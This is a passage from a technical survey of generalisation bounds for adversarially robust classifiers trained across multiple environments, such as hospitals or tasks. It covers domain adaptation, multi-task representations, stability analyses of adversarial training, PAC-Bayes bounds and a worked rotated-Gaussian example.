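The last term, the *joint error*, is small when one hypothesis does well on both environments. If the target had the same images as the source but opposite labels, the disagreement term would be zero, yet a hypothesis with a source error of 0.05 would have a target error of 0.95. The inequality would still hold because the joint error would be 1, but finding that out would require target labels.

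Deng, Mahdavi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer*, extend this type of bound to attacks and ask why robustness transfers badly. Estimating disagreement from samples requires a complexity term for *pairs* of hypotheses. For linear classifiers under an ℓ∞ attack, the attacker minimises the product (w·(x+δ))(w′·(x+δ)), where w and w′ are the two weight vectors and δ is the perturbation. When the class limits the sum of absolute weights to W, the attack adds at most a term of order

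$$W^2\,\varepsilon\,\big(\varepsilon+\|x\|_\infty\big)\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}$$

to the complexity, where ‖x‖_∞ is the largest coordinate in the data. For a single environment, the same limit on the weights removed the dependence on the dimension d. Here a factor of √d remains, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the coupling of two models.

Their proof doesn't fully support their conclusion that the complexity under attack is always larger than without one, and that robust adaptation is therefore provably harder. If the class limits the ℓ_p norm of the weights with p ≤ 2, the complexity under attack is at least as large as without one, and the two may be equal. For p > 2, their lower bound adds a negative term, so it doesn't imply an increase. Even a larger complexity would only loosen an upper bound, which doesn't prove that robust adaptation is harder.

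Their experiments with digits also suggest a different cause. A network trained under attack on MNIST's handwritten digits had a robust accuracy of 98.3 per cent there and 14.6 per cent on the house numbers in SVHN. Ordinary accuracy fell almost as far, from 99.0 to 19.4 per cent. Robust accuracy fell by more than ordinary accuracy in 13 of the 20 pairs of data sets, but by less on all four targets when SVHN was the source. The distance between the data sets can explain a loss that remains with unlimited data, whereas complexity terms can't, because they shrink as samples grow.

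*DART* (Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2024) treats the attacked target as an environment of its own. It bounds the adversarial target error by the ordinary source error plus the maximum, over all permitted perturbations of the target sample, of the sum of a disagreement term and twice the joint error. Training therefore doesn't have to attack the source images. However, the joint error can be larger than in ordinary adaptation, because the same hypothesis has to do well on both the source and the worst perturbed target. *DART* tries to reduce this error during training instead of assuming that it is small.

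Yang, Lee and Kim (2025), in *TAROT*, give a bound whose discrepancy depends on the hypothesis in use. In its simplest form, for a hypothesis h, it is

$$\sup_{h'\in H}\Big\{P_T\big[h(x')\ne h'(x)\text{ for some }x'\in B(x)\big]-P_S\big[h(x)\ne h'(x)\big]\Big\}.$$

The second hypothesis h′ labels the unperturbed inputs, and the attacker tries to make h's predictions on the target differ from those labels. If the source and target are the same, the supremum is the probability that an attack changes h's prediction. Apart from the joint error, the bound then reduces to the inequality that Zhai and colleagues used to learn robustness from unlabelled data. Because the discrepancy depends on h, training can lower it directly, which was impossible for the constants in Zou and Liu's theorem.

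In the full bound, Yang and colleagues replace the 0–1 loss with a ramp loss of margin ρ and add the term 2εL/ρ, where L is the largest rate at which the network's outputs change near a target input. This term doesn't shrink with more data. With ρ = 1 and ε = 4/255, it is 0.31 for L = 10 and reaches 1 at about L = 32. They use it to explain why starting from a network already trained to resist attacks helps so much, since that training tends to reduce L.

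Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, describe their theory as the first of its kind, although the bounds in *DART* and by Deng and colleagues came earlier. Their method is also called DART. They found that standard adversarial training on an unlabelled target improved robustness only a little and greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. Forcing predictions on clean and perturbed images to agree can make both wrong. They therefore adapt an ordinary model g first, freeze it, and train a second model h to reproduce g's predictions under attack. The adversarial error of h is then at most the probability that an attacker can make h disagree with g, plus the ordinary error of g. If g misclassifies 20 per cent of the new hospital's patches, this bound is at least 20 per cent, however robust h is.

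| Bound | Data from the target | What remains with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and Liu, fixed target | none | discrepancies between training environments, distance to the nearest mixture |
| Deng and colleagues | unlabelled | adversarial disagreement, joint error |
| Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues | unlabelled | worst-case disagreement, joint error |
| Yang and colleagues | unlabelled | robust discrepancy, joint error, 2εL/ρ |

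### Shared representations

Environments may also share the features that matter for prediction. In *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning*, Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2024) assume that t source tasks and one target task depend on the same k features of a d-dimensional input, and that each task combines these features in its own simple way. For example, one task might be to find tumours on a set of slides and another to grade them.

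The learner proceeds in two stages. It first trains one shared extractor and t separate classifiers to minimise the average adversarial error on the source tasks, with n examples from each. It then freezes the extractor and trains a new classifier under attack on m labelled examples of the target task. For losses that change at a limited rate, the excess adversarial risk on the target is, up to logarithms and constants, at most

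$$\frac1\nu\sqrt{\frac{d\,C_{\text{pred}}}{n}+\frac{d\,C_{\text{rep}}}{tn}}+\sqrt{\frac{k\,C_{\text{pred}}}{m}}+\xi.$$

C_rep is the complexity of the extractors and C_pred is that of the classifiers, both measured without an attack. ν and ξ measure how well the source tasks prepare a learner for the target task.

All tn source examples help to learn the extractor, so its complexity is divided by tn. The t classifiers have a total complexity of t C_pred, and dividing that by tn leaves C_pred/n, which doesn't shrink as tasks are added. If C_rep is 10,000 and C_pred is 10, going from one task to five divides the source term by about 2.2. Beyond about 1,000 tasks, C_pred/n is larger than C_rep/(tn), and further tasks with the same n hardly help. This limit may come from the generality of the proof. For linear extractors, Watkins and colleagues cite an earlier rate of √(k/m) + √(k²d/(tn)), in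 which the whole source term shrinks as tn grows.

The attack multiplies the source term by about √d but the target term by only about √k, because the second stage learns from k features instead of d pixels. For 784 pixels and ten features, the factors are 28 and 3.2. The target classifier therefore needs few labelled examples, which is the main advantage when the new task has little data. If the loss is smooth and some combination of extractor and classifiers has no adversarial risk on any task, the terms lose their square roots, so a term of 0.1 becomes 0.01.

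### Task diversity

None of this works if the source tasks ignore a feature that the target needs. The *task-diversity* condition rules this out. For every extractor f, it requires

$$\inf_c R^B_T(c\circ f)-R^B_T(c^*_T\circ f^*)\le\frac1\nu\Big[\inf_{c_1,\dots,c_t}\frac1t\sum_j R^B_{D_j}(c_j\circ f)-\frac1t\sum_j R^B_{D_j}(c^*_j\circ f^*)\Big]+\xi,$$

where f* is the true extractor and the starred classifiers are the best ones for it. An extractor that is nearly as good as f* on the source tasks must also be nearly as good on the target.

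Suppose the loss is squared error, there is no attack, and the two features are independent with variance 1. One source task depends only on the first feature, the other depends on the first plus a tenth of the second, and the target depends only on the second. An extractor that drops the second feature adds no error on the first source task and 0.01 on the other, an average of 0.005, but it adds 1 on the target. With ξ = 0, 1/ν is therefore at least 200, and the source tasks need at least 40,000 times as many examples as they would if ν were 1.

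*Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) explains that, for linear classifiers, diversity usually means that the smallest singular value of the matrix of their weights is bounded away from zero. Three tasks with one output each can't achieve this for ten features, because some combination of the features has no effect on any of the three outputs. Fewer tasks can be enough if each has many outputs. In the paper's setting of dynamical systems, a single task is enough if its outputs depend invertibly on all the shared features and the features vary enough.

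Nobody can check the condition from source data alone, because it involves the target's risk. In adversarial learning, it also involves adversarial risks, so tasks that are diverse for ordinary learning may not be diverse for robust learning.

A more serious obstacle for new hospitals is that Watkins and colleagues assume inputs have the same distribution in every task, which fails when hospitals stain their slides differently. Their theorem is therefore better suited to new tasks on familiar kinds of slides than to an existing task on slides from a new hospital. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024) allows the input distributions to differ but does not cover adversarial attacks.

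Their rate has no 1/√t term because the tasks are fixed and the diversity condition links them to the target. If the tasks are instead sampled at random and the aim is low average risk, shared structure doesn't necessarily remove that term. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), every task has the same simple Gaussian form, but the bound for adversarial training on T sampled tasks still contains a term of order 1/√T.

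## Bounds that follow the training algorithm

The excess-risk bound for AERM assumes exact minimisation of the adversarial training error. Training a neural network can fail to achieve this because the attack may miss the worst perturbation or the gradient steps may not reach the best hypothesis.

Let h_out be the network that training produces, and let L̂_A(h) be the average training loss under the attack A used during training. Compared with h*, the best hypothesis in the class, the network's adversarial training error is

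$$\hat L^B(h_{out})-\hat L^B(h^*)=\underbrace{\hat L^B(h_{out})-\hat L_A(h_{out})}_{e_{att}}+\underbrace{\hat L_A(h_{out})-\hat L^B(h^*)}_{e_{opt}}.$$

The excess risk is therefore at most 2γ + e_att + e_opt, where γ is the largest gap between training error and true risk over the class. More hospitals and patches reduce γ but need not reduce the other two terms.

### Attacks that miss the worst perturbation

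Suppose projected gradient descent fools a tumour classifier on 30 per cent of the training patches. The true adversarial training error is then at least 0.30. Verification methods give an upper bound by proving for some inputs that no permitted perturbation causes a mistake. If a verifier proves this for 55 per cent of the patches, the true error is at most 0.45 and e_att is at most 0.15. The safe value to put into Zou and Liu's theorem is 0.45. Narrowing the range requires a stronger attack or a better verifier.

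The theorem also holds for losses under one fixed attack, provided we measure the complexity with those losses. The figure of 0.30 then bounds the error that this attack causes at new hospitals, but a stronger attack could cause more error.

### Convergence of adversarial training

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, bound e_opt for very wide networks. Training starts from random weights and keeps each layer within a distance of r/√q of its starting point, where q is the number of units per layer. Here h* is the best network within that distance. For J layers and d input coordinates, some training step brings e_opt down to a chosen target e, with high probability, if

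$$q\gtrsim\max\Big\{\frac{r^9J^{16}}{e^7},\;d^2\Big\}\quad\text{and}\quad T\gtrsim\frac{r^2J^2}{e^2},$$

where T is the number of steps and the signs hide constants. The loss has to be smooth and convex in the network's output, as cross-entropy is.

The proof uses the fact that a very wide network is almost linear in its weights near their random initial values. This makes the loss almost convex for fixed perturbations. The perturbations change at every step, so Gao and colleagues treat the attack as the opponent in online learning, who chooses a new loss in each round.

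Halving the target e requires four times as many steps and up to 128 times the width. With ten layers, r = 1 and a target of 0.1, the formula gives 10²³ units per layer, so it doesn't describe any real network. For two layers and a smooth activation function, a width of order r⁴/e² is enough, and the weights don't need an explicit limit.

The theorem allows any attack, however weak, so it can't guarantee robustness. For example, an attack that leaves every input unchanged satisfies the conditions. Training then makes e_opt small, but e_att can be large because the training data included no perturbed inputs.

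A small e_opt also doesn't guarantee a low training error, since h* might have a high one. For two-layer networks, Gao and colleagues show that a network with low worst-case training loss exists near the initial weights if a related kernel method can fit all the perturbed inputs. The width this requires can grow exponentially with d. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, show that polynomial width and running time are enough for ReLU networks, under conditions on the data that they consider natural.

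Wide networks create a problem for the other half of the bound, though. Gao and colleagues prove that a class able to robustly fit every labelling of n well-separated examples in d dimensions has a VC dimension of at least order nd. Without an attack, order n log n is enough. For 10,000 images of 784 pixels, these are about 7.8 million and 92,000, ignoring constants. A class this flexible makes Zou and Liu's bound vacuous on such examples, so a useful bound for these networks has to cover only the hypotheses that training is likely to reach.

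### Algorithmic stability

An algorithm is *β-uniformly stable* if replacing one training example changes the expected loss of its output by at most β on every test example. The expected gap between true risk and training error is then at most β. This gap is the expected difference between the loss on a fresh example and the loss on a training example. Both come from the same distribution, so swapping them changes none of the probabilities. The two expected losses therefore differ only because the algorithm trained on one example and not the other, and stability limits that effect to β. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, this argument works without controlling the hypotheses that the algorithm doesn't choose.

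Suppose stochastic gradient descent runs with step size α on two data sets of n examples that differ in one example. Both runs start from the same weights and pick examples in the same order, and the loss is convex, smooth and L-Lipschitz in the weights. With probability 1/n, a step picks the example that differs, and the distance between the two sets of weights grows by at most 2Lα. Otherwise both runs use the same example, and the distance doesn't grow if α is small enough. After T steps, the expected distance is therefore at most 2LαT/n.

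The second part of this argument fails under attack, because the worst perturbation can jump when the weights barely change. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) gives an example with one weight θ, input x = 1 and loss ln(1 + e^{θx}). If the attacker can shift x by ε, the worst input is 1 + ε for positive θ and 1 − ε for negative θ. The slope of the loss at θ = 0 therefore jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2. Two runs with θ on either side of zero take different steps even when they use the same training example.

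Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, show that such jumps have a size of at most 2L_zε, where L_z limits how fast the gradient changes with the input. Each step can then add 2L_zεα to the distance, whichever example it uses. For convex losses, the expected gap is at most

$$L\Big(2L_z\varepsilon+\frac{2L}{n}\Big)T\alpha.$$

With L = L_z = 1, ε = 4/255 and n = 10,000, the attack's term in the bracket is 0.031 and the other term is 0.0002. At a step size of 0.01, the bound reaches 1 after about 3,170 steps, compared with 500,000 without the attack. If the attack can miss the worst perturbation by a distance of up to Δ, ε becomes ε + Δ in the bound. Since Δ is at most 2ε, this can triple the attack's term.

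Xing, Song and Cheng, in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, had earlier bounded the distance between the two runs by a quantity of order Lα(√T + T/n). Xiao and colleagues object that this doesn't depend on ε and so stays large even when the attack is negligible. But their own bound is the larger of the two for long runs. Since both hold for convex losses, we can take the smaller, and the attack's contribution to the distance is at most of order

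$$\alpha\,\min\big\{L\sqrt T,\;2L_z\varepsilon T\big\}.$$

The combined bound grows in proportion to T at first and to √T after about (L/(2L_zε))² steps, and this change happens sooner for a larger radius. In experiments with a constant step size, Xiao and colleagues found that robust test accuracy fell at a rate close to T for small radii and closer to √T for large ones. They don't explain why. The combined bound is a possible explanation, but neural networks don't have convex losses, so the match could be a coincidence.

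### Robust overfitting

Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, compares test errors on CIFAR-10 for networks whose training error is close to zero. The test error is about 4 per cent in ordinary training and 51.4 per cent in adversarial training. The test error under attack also starts to rise while the training error is still falling, which is known as *robust overfitting*. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, this happened at around epoch 100 of 200, when they cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.01.

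Their explanation combines the stability bound with a standard bound on the optimisation error. If D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, the excess risk in one environment is at most

$$T\alpha\Big(2LL_z\varepsilon+\frac{2L^2}{n}\Big)+\frac{D^2}{T\alpha}+L^2\alpha.$$

The first term rises with T and the second falls, so there is a best time to stop. With the earlier numbers and D = 1, the best time is after about 560 steps, compared with 7,070 without the attack, and the bound at that point is 0.37 instead of 0.04. Early stopping does help adversarial training in practice. So does averaging the weights over the whole run, which halves the bound on the generalisation gap.

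The explanation fails for very large samples. After a fixed number of steps, the weights lie within a bounded distance of the start, and the complexity of networks with bounded weights shrinks to zero as n grows, even under attack. The gap between true risk and training error must therefore vanish too, even though the attack's term stays constant and so suggests that the gap would persist with unlimited data. Xiao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order L_zεα√T on the distance between two sets of weights, but that distance doesn't have to produce a gap in error.

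A better test is to change the algorithm so that the attack's term disappears. In *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add a penalty (k/2)‖w − u‖², which ties the weights w to a slowly moving anchor u. For a fixed anchor and a large enough k, the penalised problem has a single solution, and replacing one example moves that solution by at most 2L/(kn). The anchor then takes a small step towards the solution. The stability bound for the whole procedure shrinks like 1/n and has no separate term in ε. In their experiments, the procedure largely prevented the late rise in test error, but a large gap between training and test accuracy remained, which they attribute to a shortage of data.

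Tian instead blames the attack used in training. Projected gradient descent usually moves each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. When a gradient is close to zero, a tiny change in the weights can flip its sign and reverse the perturbation. Tian's bound depends on how strongly the attack magnifies small differences in this way, and it needs no smoothness assumption on the adversarial loss. There are many other explanations, and Tian notes that two of them conflict. In one, the cause is fitting examples with a large adversarial loss, and in the other it is fitting examples with a small one. The remedies proposed so far reduce the robust test error by only a few percentage points, so there may well be several causes.

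### Replacing a whole environment

To bound the classifier's error at a new hospital, we need the algorithm to be stable when we replace a hospital together with all its patches, not just one patch. Maurer used a definition of this kind for meta-learning in 2005. In the version that *Meta Discovery* (2021) restates, we remove one task's entire sample. Maurer's bound also requires stability within each task, as *On Data Efficiency of Meta-learning* (2021) explains, because the learner adapts to every new task. Zou and Liu's learner doesn't adapt, so stability at the hospital level is enough.

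Let β_env be the largest change in expected adversarial loss on any test example when we replace one environment and its n examples. The swapping argument works as before, with whole environments in place of examples, and the expected gap between average adversarial risk and training error is at most β_env. For stochastic gradient descent on the pooled data, a step picks a patch from the replaced hospital with probability 1/t, so for convex losses

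$$\beta_{env}\le L\Big(2L_z\varepsilon+\frac{2L}{t}\Big)T\alpha.$$

In this bound, the number of environments replaces the number of examples. With five hospitals, the second term in the bracket is 0.4, about 13 times the attack term, 0.031. The two terms are equal at 64 hospitals, so the attack adds relatively little to the bound until there are dozens of environments.

The bound is loose when hospitals are alike. If each step used the average gradient over all the data, replacing one hospital would change that average, at any given weights, by only 1/t of the difference between the old and new hospitals' gradients. This change is close to zero when the hospitals are similar and have many patches.

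Bounds based on replacing only a few examples can look much stronger. *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2021) gives a bound of order 1/(tn) for strongly convex losses without attacks, but it applies to tasks that also occur in training. For unseen tasks, the result depends on how close their distributions are to the training distributions. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) uses "stability" differently, to mean how much the error of one *fixed* hypothesis changes when the source environments change. This is closer to a discrepancy between environments and involves no retraining.

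### Federated adversarial training

In *federated learning*, hospitals train a shared model without sending their slides to anyone. Each hospital, or *client*, updates a copy of the model on its own data, and a server averages the copies. Ding, An and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?*, analyse the stability of this procedure under attack. With t clients and at least n examples from each, one of their bounds is of order

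$$\varepsilon T\log T+\frac{T\sqrt{\Delta_0\log T}+(1+\varepsilon)\,D_{max}\,T\log T}{tn},$$

where Δ₀ is the initial excess risk and D_max measures how much the clients' distributions differ, both before and after the attack. The first term again comes from the non-smooth loss. Ding and colleagues get a better dependence on T by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights.

Ding and colleagues treat the clients as fixed and replace one example at a time, so differences between clients appear only in a term divided by tn, and their effect on the bound becomes negligible with enough data. The bound applies to new patients at the participating hospitals. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) considers training without a central server, and its bound for convex losses also grows with the attack's strength and the number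 of steps.

*Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) draws the clients from a distribution and covers clients that took no part in training. Its bounds are small when the trained model reveals little about which clients participated and which examples they used. The bounds are for non-adversarial learning, but bounds of this type usually require only a bounded loss, so the argument should also apply to adversarial error.

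### PAC-Bayes bounds for sampled environments

PAC-Bayes bounds cover learners that output a probability distribution P over hypotheses and draw a hypothesis from it for each prediction. The price of learning is the relative entropy KL(P‖P₀), which measures how far P has moved from a reference distribution P₀ chosen before seeing the data. (Most authors call P₀ the "prior", but it has nothing to do with the prior p over environments.)

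Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, apply these bounds to robots. An environment is a field of obstacles or an object to grasp, and the loss is 1 if the robot crashes or drops the object. They simulate each hypothesis in t sampled environments. With probability at least 1 − δ, every P satisfies

$$L_p(P)\le\hat L(P)+\sqrt{\frac{KL(P\|P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt t/\delta)}{2t}}.$$

They compute their final figures from a sharper version, which bounds the relative entropy between Bernoulli distributions with means L̂(P) and L_p(P) by the numerator above divided by t. The two versions differ most when the training error is low. With t = 100, δ = 0.01, P = P₀ and zero training error, the square-root version gives a bound of 0.195 and the sharper one gives 0.073.

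| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot, 50 policies | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Ground robot, 50 policies | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Ground robot, ten adjustable parameters | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Robot arm grasping objects | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Drone avoiding obstacles | 1,000 | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

These guarantees are tight. With 100 environments and δ = 0.01, the environment-level confidence term in Zou and Liu's theorem is 0.52 on its own, while the entire bound on the ground robot's failure rate is 0.178. The small number of policies explains much of this, since with a uniform P₀ over 50 policies the relative entropy can't exceed ln 50, or about 3.9. In the grasping task, Majumdar and colleagues trained only the last three layers of the network. The drone's 18 successes in 20 flights are weaker evidence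 than they look, because they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent.

None of these experiments involved an attack on the robot's inputs, but the theorem only needs one number between 0 and 1 from each independent environment. For the 0–1 loss, that number can be the average worst-case loss on n patches from one hospital. Its expected value is the average adversarial risk, so

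$$L_p^B(P)\le\hat L^B(P)+\sqrt{\frac{KL(P\|P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt t/\delta)}{2t}}.$$

The bound has no separate example-level term, and n doesn't appear in it. With ten hospitals, δ = 0.05 and P = P₀, the last term is 0.49, compared with 1.40 for the environment-level confidence term in Zou and Liu's theorem. If the training error is zero, the sharper version gives 0.38. The earlier argument about a hypothesis that fails completely in some environments shows that no valid bound could go below 0.26 here. The training error still has to come from a verifier or an exact attack.

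For large networks, the relative entropy KL(P‖P₀) can make the bound too loose to be useful. If P and P₀ are Gaussian with equal variances and training moves each of a million weights by one standard deviation, KL(P‖P₀) is 500,000, which is too large even with data from 1,000 hospitals. Centring P₀ on a network already trained on other hospitals' slides would reduce it, because the weights would then move less.

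The same inequality applies to a single environment, with n examples in place of t environments. If KL(P‖P₀) = 100 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.16 for 2,000 patches from one hospital but 0.73 for 100 hospitals. Xiao and colleagues cite PAC-Bayes bounds for adversarial error in one environment by Farnia and colleagues (2018) and by Xiao and co-authors (2023). These bounds depend on the norms of the trained weights but not on the algorithm that found them, so they can't explain why one training method overfits more than another. For learners that adapt, *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability* (2021) combines PAC-Bayes across tasks with stability within each task.

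Majumdar and colleagues also allow the environments to change after training, with new ones drawn from a distribution p′ that satisfies KL(p′‖p) ≤ b. The relative entropy between Bernoulli distributions with means L_{p′}(P) and L_p(P) is then also at most b. In their example the new obstacles were larger on average, with b = 0.0819, so a failure rate of 7 per cent under p could rise to about 19 per cent under p′. With 5,000 training environments, they guaranteed a success rate of at least 80.3 per cent under any such change and measured 91.8 per cent for the larger obstacles. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) limits changes in the distribution of federated clients in a similar way.

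Adding training environments doesn't reduce the allowance for b. The allowance also can't cover entirely new kinds of environment. For example, if p gives rural clinics zero probability and p′ doesn't, KL(p′‖p) is infinite and there is no guarantee.

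## An exactly solvable model: rotated Gaussian environments

Zou and Liu give an example model simple enough that we can calculate the adversarial error exactly and compare it with the bounds. Its three environments differ only by a rotation.

In each environment e, the labels −1 and +1 are equally likely, and an input with label y is Gaussian with mean yμₑ and variance σ² in every direction. The vector μₑ is μ in environment 0. Rotating μ by an angle α gives the vector for environment 1, and rotating by α again gives the vector for environment 2. For tissue patches, the inputs might be two colour measurements, with the stain determining which combination of them separates tumour from healthy tissue.

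The learner uses a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of w·x, and the attacker may move x by a Euclidean distance of up to ε.

### The adversarial error depends only on an angle

The attacker does most damage by moving x straight against the correct side of the boundary, which lowers the margin y w·x by ε‖w‖. Before the attack, the margin has a Gaussian distribution with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The classifier fails when the margin is below ε‖w‖, so its adversarial error is

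$$R^B(w)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}-\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|w\|}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon-\|\mu\|\cos\theta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and θ is the angle between w and μ. The best choice is w = μ. With ‖μ‖ = 2, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, it has an error of Φ(−1.5) ≈ 0.067, compared with 0.023 without the attack.

A more flexible classifier wouldn't help. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, prove that linear classifiers are optimal among all classifiers for two Gaussian classes of this kind. Here, the attacker can shift every input by ε towards the other class, which produces two Gaussian classes whose means are closer together. The best classifier for those is linear and has exactly the error above.

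### The best classifier for two pooled environments

Zou and Liu pool two environments whose means μ₁ and μ₂ have equal length and are an angle β apart. They state that w = μ₁ + μ₂, which bisects the angle, minimises the adversarial error if β ≤ 2 arccos(ε/‖μ‖). They set the derivative of the error with respect to the angle of w to zero and check that the second derivative is positive. This shows only that the bisector is a local minimum, but a different argument proves that it is the global minimum.

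Let a = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2 and b = (μ₁ − μ₂)/2, which are perpendicular because μ₁ and μ₂ have the same length. An input with label y is then y(a + b) or y(a − b) plus noise, with equal probability. Its component along b is equally likely to be centred on +b or −b for either label, so only the component along a carries information about the label. If the attacker shifts every input by ε along a towards the other class, no classifier can have an error below Φ((ε − ‖a‖)/σ), provided ‖a‖ ≥ ε. The classifier w = a has exactly this error under the worst attack.

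The length of a is ‖μ‖cos(β/2), so the condition ‖a‖ ≥ ε is the same as Zou and Liu's condition on the angle. If a is shorter than ε, the attacker can make the two pooled classes identical, so every classifier has an error of at least one half.

### Training on two environments and testing on the third

Zou and Liu's Theorem 3.4 compares the three ways of choosing two training environments. If the learner trains on environments 0 and 2, the bisector points exactly along the mean of environment 1. If it trains on 0 and 1, the bisector is α/2 from each of their means and 3α/2 from that of environment 2. Training on 1 and 2 and testing on 0 is the mirror image. The test errors are therefore

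$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon-\|\mu\|}{\sigma}\right)\ \text{for the outer pair},\qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon-\|\mu\|\cos(3\alpha/2)}{\sigma}\right)\ \text{for an adjacent pair}.$$

The theorem's term for these quantities is "adversarial accuracy", but they are errors. The theorem assumes that α ≤ arccos(ε/‖μ‖), which is about 75.5° here. This condition ensures that the bisector is optimal even for the outer pair.

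| α | Outer pair: training error | Outer pair: test error | Adjacent pair: training error | Adjacent pair: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.076 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.089 |
| 30° | 0.109 | 0.067 | 0.076 | 0.180 |
| 45° | 0.180 | 0.067 | 0.089 | 0.395 |
| 60° | 0.309 | 0.067 | 0.109 | 0.691 |

At 30°, the classifier trained on the outer pair has a test error of 0.067, and the one trained on an adjacent pair has a test error of 0.180. The adjacent pair gives the lower training error, because two similar environments are easier to fit with one classifier. Choosing between the two classifiers by training error would therefore select the worse one at every angle in the table.

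The mean vector must also lie in the plane of rotation. In three dimensions it might have a component along the axis, which the rotation leaves unchanged. The sum of the outer means would then not point exactly along the middle mean.

### Distance and position

Zou and Liu measure distance by the average angle between the test mean and the two training means. This average is α when the middle environment is the test environment and 3α/2 when either of the others is. They conclude that a smaller distance leads to better robustness. They regard the model as a simplified version of RotatedMNIST, a dataset of rotated digits on which they observed a similar pattern.

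The average angle doesn't determine the error in general. Suppose the test environment is at 30°. Training environments at 0° and 60° have an average distance of 30° from it and give a test error of 0.067. Training environments at 0° and 20° have an average distance of only 20°, but their bisector is at 10° and the test error is 0.084. In this model, the error depends on the angle between the test mean and the bisector, so it helps to have training environments on both sides of the test environment.

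Zou and Liu intended the example to illustrate the distance term, an adversarial discrepancy, in their bound for few environments. For α = 30°, this term is about 0.11 when the middle environment is the target and 0.39 when an outer one is, so it ranks the two cases correctly. The full bound is far above the true error even with unlimited data, at about 0.56 compared with 0.067 for the middle environment and 0.65 compared with 0.180 for an outer one.

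This does not show how the error depends on the number of environments, because both examples use a pair of environments with fixed angles, and the learner knows every distribution exactly. To study sampling, we have to draw the angles at random.

### Drawing the rotation angles from a prior

This extension is an illustration, not a result of Zou and Liu. Each environment i has a rotation angle ψ_i, in radians, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The environment's mean vector has length ‖μ‖ and points in the direction ψ_i.

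The best fixed classifier w points at angle zero. The error in an environment grows with the angle between its mean and w, and small rotations are more likely than large ones, so turning w to either side raises the average error.

A simple learner can estimate this direction by averaging label times input over all the training data:

$$\hat w=\frac{1}{tn}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{j=1}^{n}y_{ij}x_{ij}.$$

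Schmidt and colleagues use the same classifier for a single environment in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), the source of the earlier result on Gaussian classes.

Each product y_ij x_ij has mean μ_i, so ŵ is the average of the t mean vectors plus Gaussian noise with variance σ²/(tn) in each direction. For small angles, the direction of ŵ is approximately the average of the ψ_i plus the sideways noise divided by ‖μ‖. Its expected squared distance from the best direction is therefore

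$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta^2]\approx\frac{s^2}{t}+\frac{\sigma^2}{\|\mu\|^2\,tn}.$$

As in the variance calculation for a single hypothesis, the first term doesn't depend on n. Near the best direction, the excess risk is proportional to the squared angle. With s = 0.2 (about 11.5°) and the other numbers as before, the excess risk is about 0.15 θ̂², and the best possible average adversarial risk is about 0.072.

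The table shows three ways to divide 500 examples. The last column gives the environment-level confidence term in the sharper version of the general bound on excess risk, with U = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Environments | Examples in each | Squared angular error | Excess risk | Term in the general bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.0085 | 0.0013 | 2.08 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.0013 | 0.0002 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.21 |

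With n fixed, the excess risk falls like 1/t, whereas the general bound falls like 1/√t. Ten times as many environments therefore reduce the excess risk by a factor of ten, but the bound by a factor of about three. The faster rate doesn't contradict the lower bound of order 1/√t by Gouk and colleagues, which is for the hardest prior.

The learner still can't measure its own error this quickly. In all three rows, the training error of the best fixed classifier has a standard deviation of about 0.012, mostly because there are only 500 examples. With five environments, the learner's classifier is typically within about 0.001 of the best one, but the estimate of its error rate is much less precise.

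### Why the rate is faster

One reason is that the error in each environment changes smoothly as the classifier turns. At the best direction, the first-order changes cancel on average, so a small angular error increases the average error only in proportion to its square. By contrast, in the hard cases behind the general bound, a hypothesis can be right in one environment and completely wrong in the next.

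*Bernstein's condition* generalises this. It requires the average squared difference between the losses of a hypothesis and the best one to be at most a constant times the excess risk, so comparisons with nearly optimal hypotheses contain little noise. Van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015) show in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* that an equivalent condition lets empirical risk minimisation reach a rate of 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/√n when losses are bounded and the hypothesis class isn't too large.

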